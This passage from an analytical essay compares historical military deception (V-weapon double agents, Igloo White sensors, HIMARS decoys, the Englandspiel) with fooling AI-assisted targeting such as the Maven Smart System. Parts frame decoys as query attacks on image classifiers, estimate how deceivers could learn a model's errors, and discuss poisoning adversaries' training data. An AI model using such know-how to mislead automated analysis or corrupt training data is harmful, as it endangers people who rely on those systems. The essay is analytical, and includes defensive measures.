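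The study also argues that the rockets scattered too widely for the deception to have any measurable effect. The first two landed 16 seconds and 16 miles apart, though the Germans had presumably aimed them at the same place. This argument is less convincing, because the average position of widely scattered rockets can still be measured. The study assigned 679 rockets to the London group, about 24 a week, with a standard deviation of 10 kilometres. Two weekly averages would typically differ by about 2.9 kilometres by chance, so a single step of two miles (3.2 kilometres) could easily be due to chance. But four such steps in the same direction would add up to 13 kilometres, which should be detectable. The absence of a clear drift in the London group is therefore the stronger evidence against Masterman.

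Over the whole campaign, the centre of the London group was about 10 kilometres east-north-east of Tower Bridge, so it is also possible that the deception worked from the first rocket to the last, leaving no shift to find. *Double cross* calls this unlikely, partly because Masterman dated the effect to a particular month. It also cites Walter Dornberger, a leader of the German rocket programme, who wrote that most intelligence arrived too late to help with aiming. On balance, the double agents probably deceived the Germans who plotted the impacts, but nobody has shown that the rockets landed anywhere different as a result.

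### Why this resembles repeated queries

The V-weapon deception is the closest wartime equivalent to the query attacks that researchers run on image classifiers. The British sent false reports, the Germans processed them, and the British measured where the next missiles landed. The result was a distance and a direction, so it resembled a confidence score more than a label. In principle, the British could have detected a small change in the German aim even if London was still the target. They could then change the reports and measure again, and they did so for months.

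The missiles arrived at an average of about 30 a day in the summer of 1944, and the Germans could not hide where they landed. No other channel in the war offered this combination. Garbo's message of 9 June 1944 could be sent only once, and an intercepted assessment might not mention the subject that interested the deceiver.

The feedback was still much slower and harder to interpret than a model's output. The British needed days of bomb impacts to detect a shift of a few kilometres, and in that time the wind, the launch crews and the defences could change the pattern. If each useful result took three days, the 180 queries that Liu and colleagues' attack needs on average would take about 18 months, longer than the V-weapon campaign.

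The British also could not easily compare the target's behaviour with and without the deception. They could have sent accurate reports for a fortnight to see whether the Germans lengthened their range. This might have settled the argument about cause, but if the Germans had responded, more bombs would have fallen on the most crowded part of London.

### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

People processed the false reports in the V-weapon case, but the American campaign Igloo White used computers for part of the analysis. From the late 1960s until the early 1970s, American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and ground-vibration sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. Aircraft overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where computers helped analysts pick out convoys and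 estimate their speed and direction. Controllers then sent aircraft to attack.

A strike gave North Vietnam feedback on this whole chain. If bombs fell on a stretch of road where the only "truck" was a loudspeaker, the false signal had probably got past the sensor, the computer and the analyst. Sometimes there were few other checks. Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, describes in *The Closed World* (1996) how a fighter's own computer could steer it to a map square while the computers at the centre controlled its bomb release, without the pilot seeing a target.

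Edwards also writes that the North Vietnamese drew bombs onto empty jungle by confusing the sensors with bags of urine and recordings of trucks. Edwards's general account can't establish how often the trick worked, though the story is plausible and other writers often repeat it. The Americans were already bombing the trail heavily, sometimes at places chosen in advance, so many bombs would have landed on empty jungle without any deception. To attribute a strike to a recording, one would need to know what the sensor picked up, what the centre concluded and why the aircraft went there. More ordinary countermeasures, such as camouflage, bypass roads and driving at night, are better documented.

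American claims of success were another clue. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71. Senate staff who visited Laos in 1971 reported that the truck kills claimed for the previous year greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance aircraft also found far fewer wrecks than the claims implied.

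The North Vietnamese knew roughly how many trucks they had lost, so they could have used any public American claim to judge how badly the Americans were counting. But overcounting does not prove deception. Crews attacked at night, counted a hit as a kill when the truck could still be repaired, and may have counted some trucks more than once, so they misjudged the results of real attacks on real trucks. Even if some of the targets were false, the North Vietnamese could not have determined from the totals whether the error began with the sensors, the analysts or the aircrews.

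### Decoy launchers in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine began using the American HIMARS rocket launcher, and Russia made it a priority target. Ukraine put out wooden decoys of the launcher. *The Washington Post* reported that August, citing Ukrainian officials, that the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles after a few weeks. Russian drones spotted the decoys and passed their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles. This result encouraged Ukraine to build more decoys.

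The launches are strong evidence that Russia accepted the decoys as real. Long-range cruise missiles are expensive and Russia had a limited supply, so whoever approved the launches must have thought the targets fairly likely to be real. The strike locations also support this, because a missile that flies hundreds of kilometres to hit a wooden truck in a field was probably aimed at the truck. However, the figure of ten comes from Ukraine, which had an interest in making its decoys look effective.

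The strikes do not show that any software made the mistake. The reported chain ran from a drone to a ship, and a drone operator who saw a launcher-shaped object on screen could have made the identification alone. A recognition model might have made it instead, or an officer might have ignored a model's doubtful answer because HIMARS was such a valuable target. Ukraine would have seen the same result in each case.

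Russia also claimed in July 2022 to have destroyed four launchers, while American officials said that it had not destroyed any. By late August, Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent, an American diplomat told the *Post*. If the Russian military believed its figures, these announcements were useful feedback, because they would mean that the decoys had fooled the people assessing the damage as well as those choosing the targets. But a defence ministry also announces victories to encourage its own public. A claim is more informative when it matches the date and place of a particular strike on a decoy, because the deceiver then at least knows which strike the ministry was describing.

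More recent cases are often harder to interpret. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices, suggesting soldiers where there were none. Dozens of armed ground robots then attacked where the Russians did not expect them, with drones overhead, and took a section of trench. Ukraine wanted the trench, but its capture is poor evidence that the loudspeakers fooled the Russians, who had never faced an attack like this and might have lost the position without the recordings. Russian soldiers turning to fire at the voices would have been much better evidence, even if the attack had then failed.

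The same problem affects the argument, made in 2026 by analysts at the Modern War Institute, that deception has helped Ukraine's Patriot units survive. A count of missiles that hit false Patriot sites would be better evidence than the survival of the real ones. Even that count would need a baseline, since some of those missiles might otherwise have been fired at targets other than Patriots.

Cheap drones have also changed how much a strike reveals about whether the attacker believed a target was real. In 2022, a Russian officer had to decide whether a wooden launcher was worth a cruise missile. An operator with plenty of small attack drones can hit anything that looks vaguely like a launcher, including objects he thinks are probably fake. Using up ten of those drones may be all that a decoy's owner wanted, but the ten hits could be weaker evidence that anyone believed in the decoy than a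 single hit by a Kalibr cruise missile.

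## What automated analysis changes

Computers have helped to interpret signs of enemy activity for more than half a century. Igloo White processed sensor signals from Laos, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it mildly successful at best and easily spoofed. Later, in the 1980s, the KGB had VRYAN. Software now does far more of this interpretation, and far more people depend on it. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American military used in its 2026 air campaign against Iran.

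### The Maven Smart System

Maven grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The system combines many sources of data on one map, and the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with yellow boxes on the user's screen. The user can then compare available weapons, order a strike and watch the result in the same program.

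According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, about ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as telling a conference that it helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official there said the number of users had doubled since January to more than 100,000. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. None of these figures separates the targets that software found from those that planners had listed before the war, so they measure how much work went through Maven but not the models' share of it.

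Other countries have similar projects. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, says the militaries of China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK use AI in targeting. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* notes that public information on such systems is limited.

### Detection, summaries and recommendations

Maven combines three functions, and each would leave different evidence for an outsider to find.

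| Function | What the software produces | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Image detection | A label and a location | A second look at the place, or a strike on it |
| Text summarisation | A short account of many documents or detections | Wording in a leaked or intercepted report |
| Decision support | A ranking or a recommended action | Which target the enemy hits first, how soon and with what |

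Image detection gives the clearest evidence because its output refers to a particular place. If a drone arrives over the clearing in the invented case, the planners at least know which decoys it was sent to look at.

The language models in Maven can answer questions about documents and look for patterns across thousands of image detections. Summaries are harder to trace because they usually drop odd details. Such details allowed the British to recognise Garbo's convoy and the two Greek place names in German messages.

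A recommendation to strike depends not only on the target but also on which aircraft are close enough and how much fuel they have, so a deceiver who sees the strike cannot easily tell how much the decoys contributed to it.

### Faster processing

RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an intelligence official describes a picture of the battlefield that draws on dozens of data sources or more and updates every 15 minutes.

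Automated analysis shortens only part of the deceiver's wait. Suppose the next satellite pass is 12 hours away on average, and the rival then takes six hours to analyse the picture, four to decide and two to strike, so the deceiver waits 24 hours for an answer. If software cuts the analysis to seconds, the wait falls to 18 hours, because the satellite and the missile travel no faster. Replacing the satellite pass with live drone video saves more time and cuts the wait to about six hours. At six hours each, Liu and colleagues' 180 queries would take 45 days instead of six months.

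A shorter wait also makes the cause of a reaction easier to identify, since less can happen in six hours than in a day. But speed makes a hit on a decoy weaker evidence that anyone was sure the target was real. When analysts' time was scarce, only the more convincing targets reached a commander. A force that strikes an average of 340 targets a day, as the Americans did in Iran, can also strike doubtful ones.

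### Repeated errors

Two analysts may disagree about the same photograph, but an unchanged image detector will normally give it the same label every time, so any mistake reaches everyone who relies on that detector. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) calls this kind of weakness in shared foundations a "one-to-many risk."

A single success can therefore reveal a lot. Suppose the planners think the rival's software mistakes their dummies for launchers either nine times in ten or one time in ten, and consider both rates equally likely. They would put the first attempt's chance of success at 50%. If it works, they should be 90% sure that the software has the higher error rate, and their forecast for the next attempt rises to 82%. If it fails, the forecast drops to 18%. If instead a different analyst judged each picture, and each had an independent 50% chance of being fooled, the first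 result would leave the forecast at 50%. Real analysts share training and assumptions, so their errors also repeat to some extent.

The advantage is smaller in practice because the detector never gets quite the same photograph twice. The light and camera angle change, and another of the 179 sources may contradict the picture. Language models are even less consistent, since they usually choose their words partly at random and can summarise the same documents differently each time. The planners also have to know that the first attempt worked. If they have only an ambiguous sign, their forecast should rise much less.

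Repetition can help the defender too. An owner who discovers one dummy can search the stored detections for others like it.

### Model updates

The Pentagon replaced Maven's language model in mid-2026 for reasons unrelated to deception. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language tools until then. Anthropic wanted to keep restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon refused, and the dispute ended with an order to remove Claude. beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* quotes an account of deals in May with eight other companies to put their AI on classified networks.

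In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that its users now had Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

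A rival that had worked out in March how Maven's summaries treated a certain kind of document would have had little use for that knowledge by September, and it could not have used Michael's remark to date the change. But the planners with the inflatable launchers would have lost nothing, as far as they knew, because the image detectors were separate models that a different agency had produced.

Those detectors change too. Stanley describes officials developing algorithms and "pushing them out" to units, which then rework the process around them. Perry World House lists repeated updates in the war zone as one way militaries adopt AI. The Pentagon may also be announcing less about its AI than it used to. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts are urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish information as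 its predecessor did.

If there is a 30% chance each month of an update that makes what the planners have learned useless, their 82% forecast falls to 61% after three months. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a retrained model often keeps some of the old one's weaknesses. But the planners cannot see whether such an update has happened, so they would not know whether the true figure was 82% or 50%.

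The move to commercial language models lets a rival query the public versions of ChatGPT or Grok as surrogate models. Although the military's versions have had further tuning, the public ones may resemble them much more closely than a home-made surrogate would resemble a secret detector. Michael wants Maven to use several models so that the Pentagon doesn't depend on one company. A rival would then have to guess which model had read its document.

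### Model or analyst?

CSIS says human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, and Cooper says people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. An action that a deceiver can see therefore usually results from both software analysis and human judgment.

Some military writers doubt that anyone can separate human judgement from machine analysis. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible before a person judges it. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, describes AI as spreading the thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions. For example, an analyst who sees a shape that software has marked with a yellow box already has a suggestion about what it is, even if they then study it carefully.

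An outsider can roughly estimate whether the software was fooled from whether the rival reacts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags the decoys for analysts 60% of the time. Analysts believe half of the flagged decoys, but notice and believe only 10% of the ones the software missed. The rival then reacts 34% of the time, and in 88% of those cases the software had flagged the decoys. If the rival doesn't react, there is a 55% chance that the software missed the decoys and a 45% chance that it flagged them and an analyst rejected them. In this example, human review makes the reason for a failure much harder to infer than the reason for a success.

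The result depends on analysts rarely looking at pictures that the software hasn't flagged. That is plausible for a large collection of images. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its satellite images. It is less plausible for a short stretch of tense border. If analysts study every picture and believe half of the decoys whether or not the software flags them, the attacker learns nothing about the software from a reaction.

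Written reports mix human and AI judgements even more thoroughly. One American official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product until they have run it through AI at least once. A reader of a leaked report from that office could not tell which judgements came from the model, which from the staff, and which from staff who changed their minds after reading the model's version.

Even a strike that everyone can see may not show whether a deception fooled automated analysis. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. No deception is alleged, and knowing who was responsible does not by itself show whether a model, an old record or a person had picked out the building.

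### When the sensors look again

An analyst who sees twelve possible launchers in the clearing may ask for a drone or another satellite picture, much as the Abwehr asked its agents for more detail. This retasking is conduit feedback. It suggests that the first picture interested someone, and it comes before the commander has made any decision.

A drone is the easiest of these to notice. Many satellites can photograph a new place by turning, without changing orbit, so someone tracking their orbits would notice nothing. Trackers can see a change of orbit, but operators also move satellites to avoid debris or stay at the right height.

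A second picture may not be a reaction to the first. In June 2025, Maxar announced a contract to provide AI detection for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American military. The contract calls for two companies' satellites to take several images within set periods, with the models' results following a few hours later. At a site on such a schedule, the satellites will return whether or not the model has found anything. Cheap, routine collection therefore weakens the evidence from a second picture, just as cheap attack drones weaken the evidence from a strike.

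### Orders for images of Pahalgam

Governments also buy images from commercial companies, and an order may leave a record that others can see. The best-known example concerns Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, where gunmen killed 26 people on 22 April 2025. ThePrint's *Orders for Pahalgam satellite images from US firm peaked* reported that between 2 and 22 February, Maxar received at least 12 orders for images of the area, twice the usual number. There were none in March and one on 12 April, ten days before the attack.

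ThePrint, the Indian news site, had gained access to Maxar's portal for customers and partners. One subscriber told it that paying partners could see the images others had ordered, and the dates, but not who had ordered them. ThePrint drew attention to a Pakistani company that had become a Maxar partner and whose founder had been convicted in the United States of illegal exports, but it acknowledged that the data did not show who had placed the orders. Hours later, according to ThePrint, the company was no longer on Maxar's list of partners.

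Maxar called the reports "false and misleading". It said the company had not ordered new images of the area that year or old ones from Maxar's archive. Firstpost's *Why Maxar Technologies, US firm, is under scanner* (2025) also quotes Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who saw no evidence of an abnormal pattern. An Indian intelligence officer pointed out that attackers with local helpers would not need new satellite images to shoot tourists at close range.

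The numbers support Ruser. If "twice the usual number" means that Maxar normally received about six such orders in three weeks, and the orders arrived independently, 12 or more would occur by chance in about 2% of three-week periods. But the records went back to June 2024, about 15 such periods before the attack, and the chance of at least one reaching 12 is about 26%. The absence of orders in March also suggests that they came in clusters, perhaps because one customer wanted several pictures for one project, and clustering would make a busy period even less surprising.

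So the case is weak evidence that anyone used the images to plan the attack, and no evidence of retasking by software. It shows that a commercial record can reveal that someone was interested in a place without revealing who. The orders a deceiver would most like to see are also the most likely to be missing, since the same subscriber said that strategically important orders stay confidential. Companies also sometimes delay releasing images, as the Columbia Journalism Review reports Planet did with images of Gaza in 2023.

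### Corrupting the data

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as militaries rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy. They warn that this could also profoundly affect civilians who use data. One reason for such concern, according to the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026*, is that military and civilian organisations share and reuse data, so false data rarely stays in the system it was meant for.

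Some of this debate concerns data poisoning, which means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Unlike a decoy, which gives a finished model something false to interpret, poisoning changes the model itself. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' training data. The poisoner would have even less feedback than the planners with the launchers, who at least know when the satellite passes overhead. A poisoner may not know whether the rival collected the false examples, which model it trained on them, or when that model went into use.

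Officials talk about the use of AI to deceive at least as much as they talk about attempts to deceive AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference that convincing fakes were weakening leaders' confidence in digital information. He also said that attacks by AI agents were coming and that the government was working to protect its data from them. A counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had made deception "scalable" and that every source would become more suspect. If so, deceivers will find it harder to tell whether a deception worked, because analysts who distrust everything will hesitate over real launchers as well as false ones.

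Neither official gave an example of an enemy fooling an analytic system, and CSIS's account of Maven contains none. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* refers to poisoning and manipulation in experimental settings. The Chinese exercise in the Gobi Desert is closer to a real case, since decoy guns there reportedly fooled AI-assisted targeting, but the people who confirmed this were running both sides of the exercise.

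Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, wants the American military to check its software against reports from people on the ground. He worries about fake satellite images of deployments that never happened and about poisoned data in the targeting process. These checks would probably expose many decoys, since a soldier who walks up to an inflatable launcher would see that it is fake. They would also give the deceiver something to watch for, because people inspecting a decoy are easier to notice than a satellite turning its camera toward it.

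## Misread signals and signals the target falsifies

In 1944, while the Allies were using Fortitude South to make the Germans expect an attack near Calais, they also ran Fortitude North to make them fear one in Norway. They invented a British Fourth Army with headquarters in Edinburgh and began sending its false radio traffic in late March. Double agents reported on its troops, commandos raided Norwegian industry and shipping, and British officials made the kind of approaches to neutral Sweden that might precede a landing in Norway. The Allies wanted to keep German divisions in Norway and out of France. Ultra decrypts showed that the divisions stayed, and the Allies took this as a sign that the deception had worked.

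### Why the Germans stayed in Norway

Daniel and colleagues disagreed in their 1980 study for the CIA. Following the historian David Kahn, they wrote that the false radio traffic went largely unheard and that Hitler kept the troops in Norway for his own reasons. Hesketh's comparison with the German records supports them on the radio traffic.

The double agents' reports had a better chance of reaching Berlin. Garbo had invented assistants at Glasgow and at Methil, a port on Scotland's east coast, and the Norwegians Mutt and Jeff reported troops arriving in Scotland. The Fourth Army could therefore have entered German estimates even if nobody was listening to its radios. Masterman thought it "an idle and unprofitable speculation" to ask whether the agents had supported the radio signals or the signals had supported the agents. But the answer matters to a planner deciding whether to pay for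 fake radio traffic in a later operation.

Even if the Germans believed in the Fourth Army, they may not have kept troops in Norway because of it. Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts* reports that the German garrison had grown from 170,000 to 283,000 by September 1942, about eighteen months before Fortitude North began. Gunnar Hatlehol, a historian at the Narvik War and Peace Centre, traces the increase to British and Norwegian raids on the Norwegian coast in March and December 1941, which convinced Hitler that a large landing was coming.

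Germany also had good reasons to defend Norway. Endre Wrånes, a historian at the Vest-Agder Museum, points out that half the German war fleet and many submarines used Norwegian bases, and that losing Norway could have left Germany outflanked and blockaded. Hatlehol considers the garrison the minimum for a credible defence of such a long coast. Yet he thinks the British tricked Hitler into committing so much there, since the raids were small and had the effect they wanted. If he is right, the important deception may have taken place in 1941, and Fortitude North only had to maintain a belief Hitler already held. In May 1944, Hitler included an attack on Norway among the diversions he described to the Japanese ambassador.

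The number of troops is also a poor measure of what the deception achieved. Germany had 340,000 regular soldiers in Norway when the war ended, but perhaps 200,000 of them had retreated there from fighting the Soviet Union further north. By June 1944, according to Hatlehol, the Germans had quietly replaced many of the men fit for combat with older soldiers in less well-equipped units. An observer who counted divisions would have missed that Germany was moving some of its better soldiers out of Norway, which the Allies wanted to prevent.

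Historians still disagree about how much the diversion achieved. Hatlehol calls it successful because it tied up such large forces. According to a summary from the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, Barbier's book gives Fortitude North more attention than many earlier accounts do and judges the impact of Fortitude as a whole to be minimal. Most of the garrison would probably have stayed anyway. The deception may have discouraged Hitler from withdrawing part of it in the spring of 1944, but proving this would require evidence that the Germans proposed moving particular divisions and that someone rejected the proposal because of the threat from Scotland. Neither Hatlehol nor Wrånes cites such a case. For Normandy, Hitler's cancelled order of June 1944 does provide evidence of this kind.

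Tavares writes that the British could determine exactly how much the Germans believed. In Norway, decrypts could show much less than this, only where the German divisions were.

### The invasion scare of 1916

An attacker can also fail to recognise good evidence of success. In 1916, British naval intelligence under Captain Reginald Hall spread false signs of a British landing on the German-occupied Belgian coast. German troops moved towards the coast. Officers in London who did not know about the deception saw reports of the movement and concluded that Germany was preparing to invade England.

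The feint may have caused the movement, although the Germans had other reasons to guard a coast that lay close to the front and held some of their submarine bases. If it did, the reports were unusually good feedback from the target. London misread them because troops gathering on a coast to repel a landing look much like troops gathering to make one, and the people interpreting German behaviour did not know what their own side had shown the Germans.

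Handel (1987), in *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War*, counts Hall's operations among those that gave British deceivers useful experience for the next war. Telling the analysts about a deception could help prevent a mistake like the one in 1916, but it puts the deception's secrecy at risk. In February 1941, the director of military intelligence objected to the words "XX agent" even in a note MI5 had prepared for him alone. By 1944, many more people knew about the double agents, and Masterman lists this first among six dangers that nearly destroyed the system just before D-Day.

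### Operation Starkey

Starkey was the centrepiece of Cockade, the series of deceptions that failed in 1943. Coldspur's *The Demise of PROSPER* reproduces the plan, which called for an amphibious feint to force the German air force into intensive fighting for about 14 days. The Allies bombed targets in France, and Garbo passed most of the story to the Germans. On 9 September, ships sailed towards the French coast and turned back, but the German air force largely ignored them.

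At the time, the British could have explained this in at least four ways. The Germans might have missed the preparations, or seen them and recognised them as a bluff. They might have believed in the invasion but saved their fighters to defend German cities against American bombers. Or they might have stopped trusting the agents who reported it.

Later evidence, including the German judgement that Britain was too weak to invade that summer, favours the second explanation. Handel blames Starkey's failure mainly on too little preparation time and too few real forces to make the invented ones convincing. The fourth explanation was wrong, at least for Garbo. Secret sources showed early in 1944 that he was one of the two agents the Germans valued most. If the British had taken the silence over Starkey as a sign that the Germans doubted him, they might have dropped him before the following June,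 when he mattered more than any other agent.

### Three errors

These cases illustrate three errors that an attacker can make when interpreting a rival's behaviour.

| Error | Case | What observers saw | What they could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | The 1916 feint | Troops moving to the Belgian coast | Whether the troops had come to attack or to defend |
| Unknown baseline | Fortitude North | Divisions staying in Norway | Whether anyone had meant to move them |
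| Ambiguous silence | Starkey | Hardly any response in the air | Whether the Germans had missed the feint, disbelieved it or declined to fight |

Deceivers can underestimate their success as well as overestimate it. In Norway the Allies probably gave themselves too much credit, whereas in 1916 London gave its feint no credit.

The planners in the invented case could easily make all three mistakes at once. They see the brigade still in the north and credit the decoys, although its commander never planned to move it. No drone appears over the clearing, so they assume that the satellite picture has already convinced the rival. When extra air-defence units arrive in the north, the planners conclude that the rival fears the launchers, but the rival had scheduled the move months earlier. Every observation seems to fit only because the planners would also have taken a drone as a sign of success.

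### The Englandspiel

The Germans in Norway had no need to mislead anyone about why they stayed, but in the Netherlands, from 1942, they fabricated the evidence that reached London. The operation became known as the Englandspiel, or "England game".

In March 1942, German counter-intelligence arrested Huub Lauwers, a radio operator in The Hague. He worked for the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British organisation that sent agents and weapons to resistance groups in occupied Europe. The Germans made him keep transmitting. SOE had given him a security check, a deliberate mistake he was to include in his messages as long as he was free. Lauwers left it out, expecting London to understand that the Germans had caught him. London still told him where the next agents would land, and German officers were waiting for them when they arrived.

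The Germans repeated this for well over a year, using the radios and codes of each new group to call in the next. They captured more than fifty agents and killed most of them.

The Germans received excellent feedback throughout, because each time an aircraft dropped agents or weapons at a place they had agreed with London by radio, they learned that SOE still trusted the link. They also learned from London's instructions what the British hoped to do in the Netherlands. SOE thought it was receiving feedback too, since its agents seemed to be reporting recruits and sabotage, but the Germans were writing the reports. When London ordered an attack on a radio station at Kootwijk, the German officer in charge, Hermann Giskes, had a message sent saying the attackers had run into mines. He later said he also arranged for a newspaper article about an attempted sabotage, so that London would find what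 looked like independent confirmation.

The missing security checks were only one of the warnings. Leo Marks, who was responsible for SOE's codes, wrote in his memoirs that he became suspicious because the Dutch agents made so few coding mistakes. Agents working in fear and poor light normally garbled some of their messages. His colleagues had explanations for such oddities, and attributed the missing security checks, for example, to carelessness or poor training.

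Self-interest probably made those explanations attractive, as it did in the Abwehr, because the Dutch section had a growing network to show for its work. Ordinary psychology may also have contributed. *Piercing the Veil of Darkness* (Regens and Vandepeer, 2023) cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's argument that people accept information as they understand it and reject it only afterwards. If he is right, a busy officer who reads a message and moves on is left partly believing it.

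The Germans ignored a similar warning two years later. Garbo's long message of 9 June 1944 would have given British direction-finding vans ample time to locate a real spy. The historian Terry Crowdy, whom Coldspur quotes, notes that SOE told its own agents in Europe to keep their transmissions under five minutes. The Germans hunted such agents and knew how dangerous a long transmission was, yet none of them seems to have asked why the British had left Garbo alone.

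### Operation Scherhorn

In August 1944, after a Soviet offensive had destroyed much of the German army in Belarus, a Soviet double agent in Moscow radioed the Germans that about 2,000 of their soldiers were hiding in the forests behind Soviet lines. The unit did not exist. Its supposed leader, Lieutenant Colonel Heinrich Scherhorn, was a real officer, but he was a Soviet prisoner. The Germans called their effort to rescue the unit Operation Scherhorn.

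The Germans tried to check by parachuting in men to find the unit, but Soviet forces captured most of them. Some then radioed, under Soviet control, that they had reached Scherhorn. The Soviets therefore controlled both the original source and the second one German headquarters had asked for.

According to Soviet accounts, 39 supply flights followed, delivering food, weapons, radios and money. Germany also promoted Scherhorn to colonel and awarded him the Knight's Cross. His radio stayed in contact until the last days of the war.

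As in the Netherlands, the deceiver received real feedback from the target and sent forged feedback in return. The flights were especially good evidence for the Soviet controllers, because Germany was short of aircraft and fuel in the winter of 1944–45 and was sending both to a place that only a false report had named. The promotion and the medal were weaker evidence, since they required almost no resources. None of this showed whether diverting the aircraft and supplies made any difference elsewhere at the front, and the amounts were probably too small to do so.

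### Pretending to be fooled

A target that discovers a deception learns something the deceiver wants it to believe, and can pretend to believe it so that the deceiver continues. British planners feared this before D-Day. If the Germans had seen through an agent, Masterman writes, they might have "read in reverse" his messages about Calais and worked out where the Allies would really land. Some planners wanted to use only Garbo's network. Eventually, only the best agents sent the main false information, and the others continued with less important work.

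Late in 1943, several Germans went home from British internment, among them Erich Carl, who was probably an Abwehr agent. MI5 then discovered that prisoners in Carl's camp had been secretly signalling to another camp, which held men who knew about the double agents. Jeff was interned in the second camp while the British sent his messages without him. Masterman thought it almost certain that an account of Jeff's case had reached Germany, and highly likely that Tate had been exposed as well.

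The British saw no serious consequences, and Masterman supposed that the Germans had only partly believed the story, if it ever reached anyone in authority. But the British would have seen much the same if the Germans had believed every word and decided to play along. A few months later, the British were using Mutt and Jeff in Fortitude North.

A deceiver can sometimes rule out that the target is only pretending to be fooled, because the pretence would do the target too much harm. In 1943, the Germans gave Garbo a cipher that some of their own intelligence stations were using, and when they later changed it, they sent him another based on the new one. A service that suspected him would hardly have given the British such help with its real messages. A friendly question or a word of praise is much weaker evidence, because a suspicious service could offer either without harming itself.

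SOE could not convincingly pretend to trust its Dutch radio links without sending more people to their deaths. Two captured agents escaped in August 1943 and reached Switzerland that autumn. The Germans tried to discredit them in advance by radioing London that they had gone over to the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they arrived in England. But SOE had stopped trusting the links. It kept exchanging messages so as not to alert the Germans, and sent no more agents. Giskes later wrote that London's messages had become so dull that he could tell SOE had caught on. On 1 April 1944, his operators sent London a mocking farewell in plain text.

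The same difficulty partly protects the planners in the invented case, who want the brigade to stay in the north. A rival who has recognised the dummies can pretend to believe in them by leaving the brigade there, but that gives the planners what they want. The rival would do better to take the tanks south at night and leave the tents and radios behind. From a distance, the brigade would seem not to have moved, much as the number of German divisions in Norway concealed the loss of their better soldiers.

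Pretending to be fooled takes the least effort in the early steps of the chain. Suppose the rival's analysts discover that their recognition model mistakes the dummies for launchers. They can retrain the model and keep sending a drone over the clearing every few days. The planners will conclude that the model is still making the error, and may base a larger deception on it.

### What a defender can do

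Regens and Vandepeer observe that intelligence is both the path by which deception arrives and a critical means of detecting it. A defender who closed that path would lose the intelligence too, so the practical choices concern what the attacker can learn from the defender's reactions. Those reactions can reveal more than whether the defender believed the deception. The U.S. Army says one function of deception is to make an enemy reveal its strengths, weaknesses, dispositions and intentions, so a decoy that draws fire may have succeeded even if the gunners had doubts about it.

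#### Concealing damage assessments

The simplest measure is to keep quiet about results, which London's evening newspapers failed to do during the V-1 attacks. A military can stop announcing which targets it has destroyed. It can also limit access to its models' labels and confidence scores so that fewer people can leak them.

Secrecy also hides mistakes from people who might correct them. Senate staff could challenge the truck kills claimed in Laos only because they had seen the claims. If the Air Force had kept its totals secret, both North Vietnam and Congress would have learned less. Pilots and gunners also need to know what they hit, and a public that hears nothing may assume the worst. The least harmful compromise is probably to publish totals late and without places or dates, because an attacker needs those details to match a claim to a particular decoy.

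#### Delaying or varying the response

The Allies often disguised the reason for an action. When decrypts revealed the course of an enemy convoy in the Mediterranean, they would fly a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of the convoy before attacking, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. This took time and a spare aircraft, and a convoy could escape if neither was available.

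Delay alone protects the target less than it seems to. In the earlier example with live drone video, adding a fixed hour before every response would lengthen the attacker's 180 queries from 45 days to about 52. The attacker could still tell what caused each response almost as easily.

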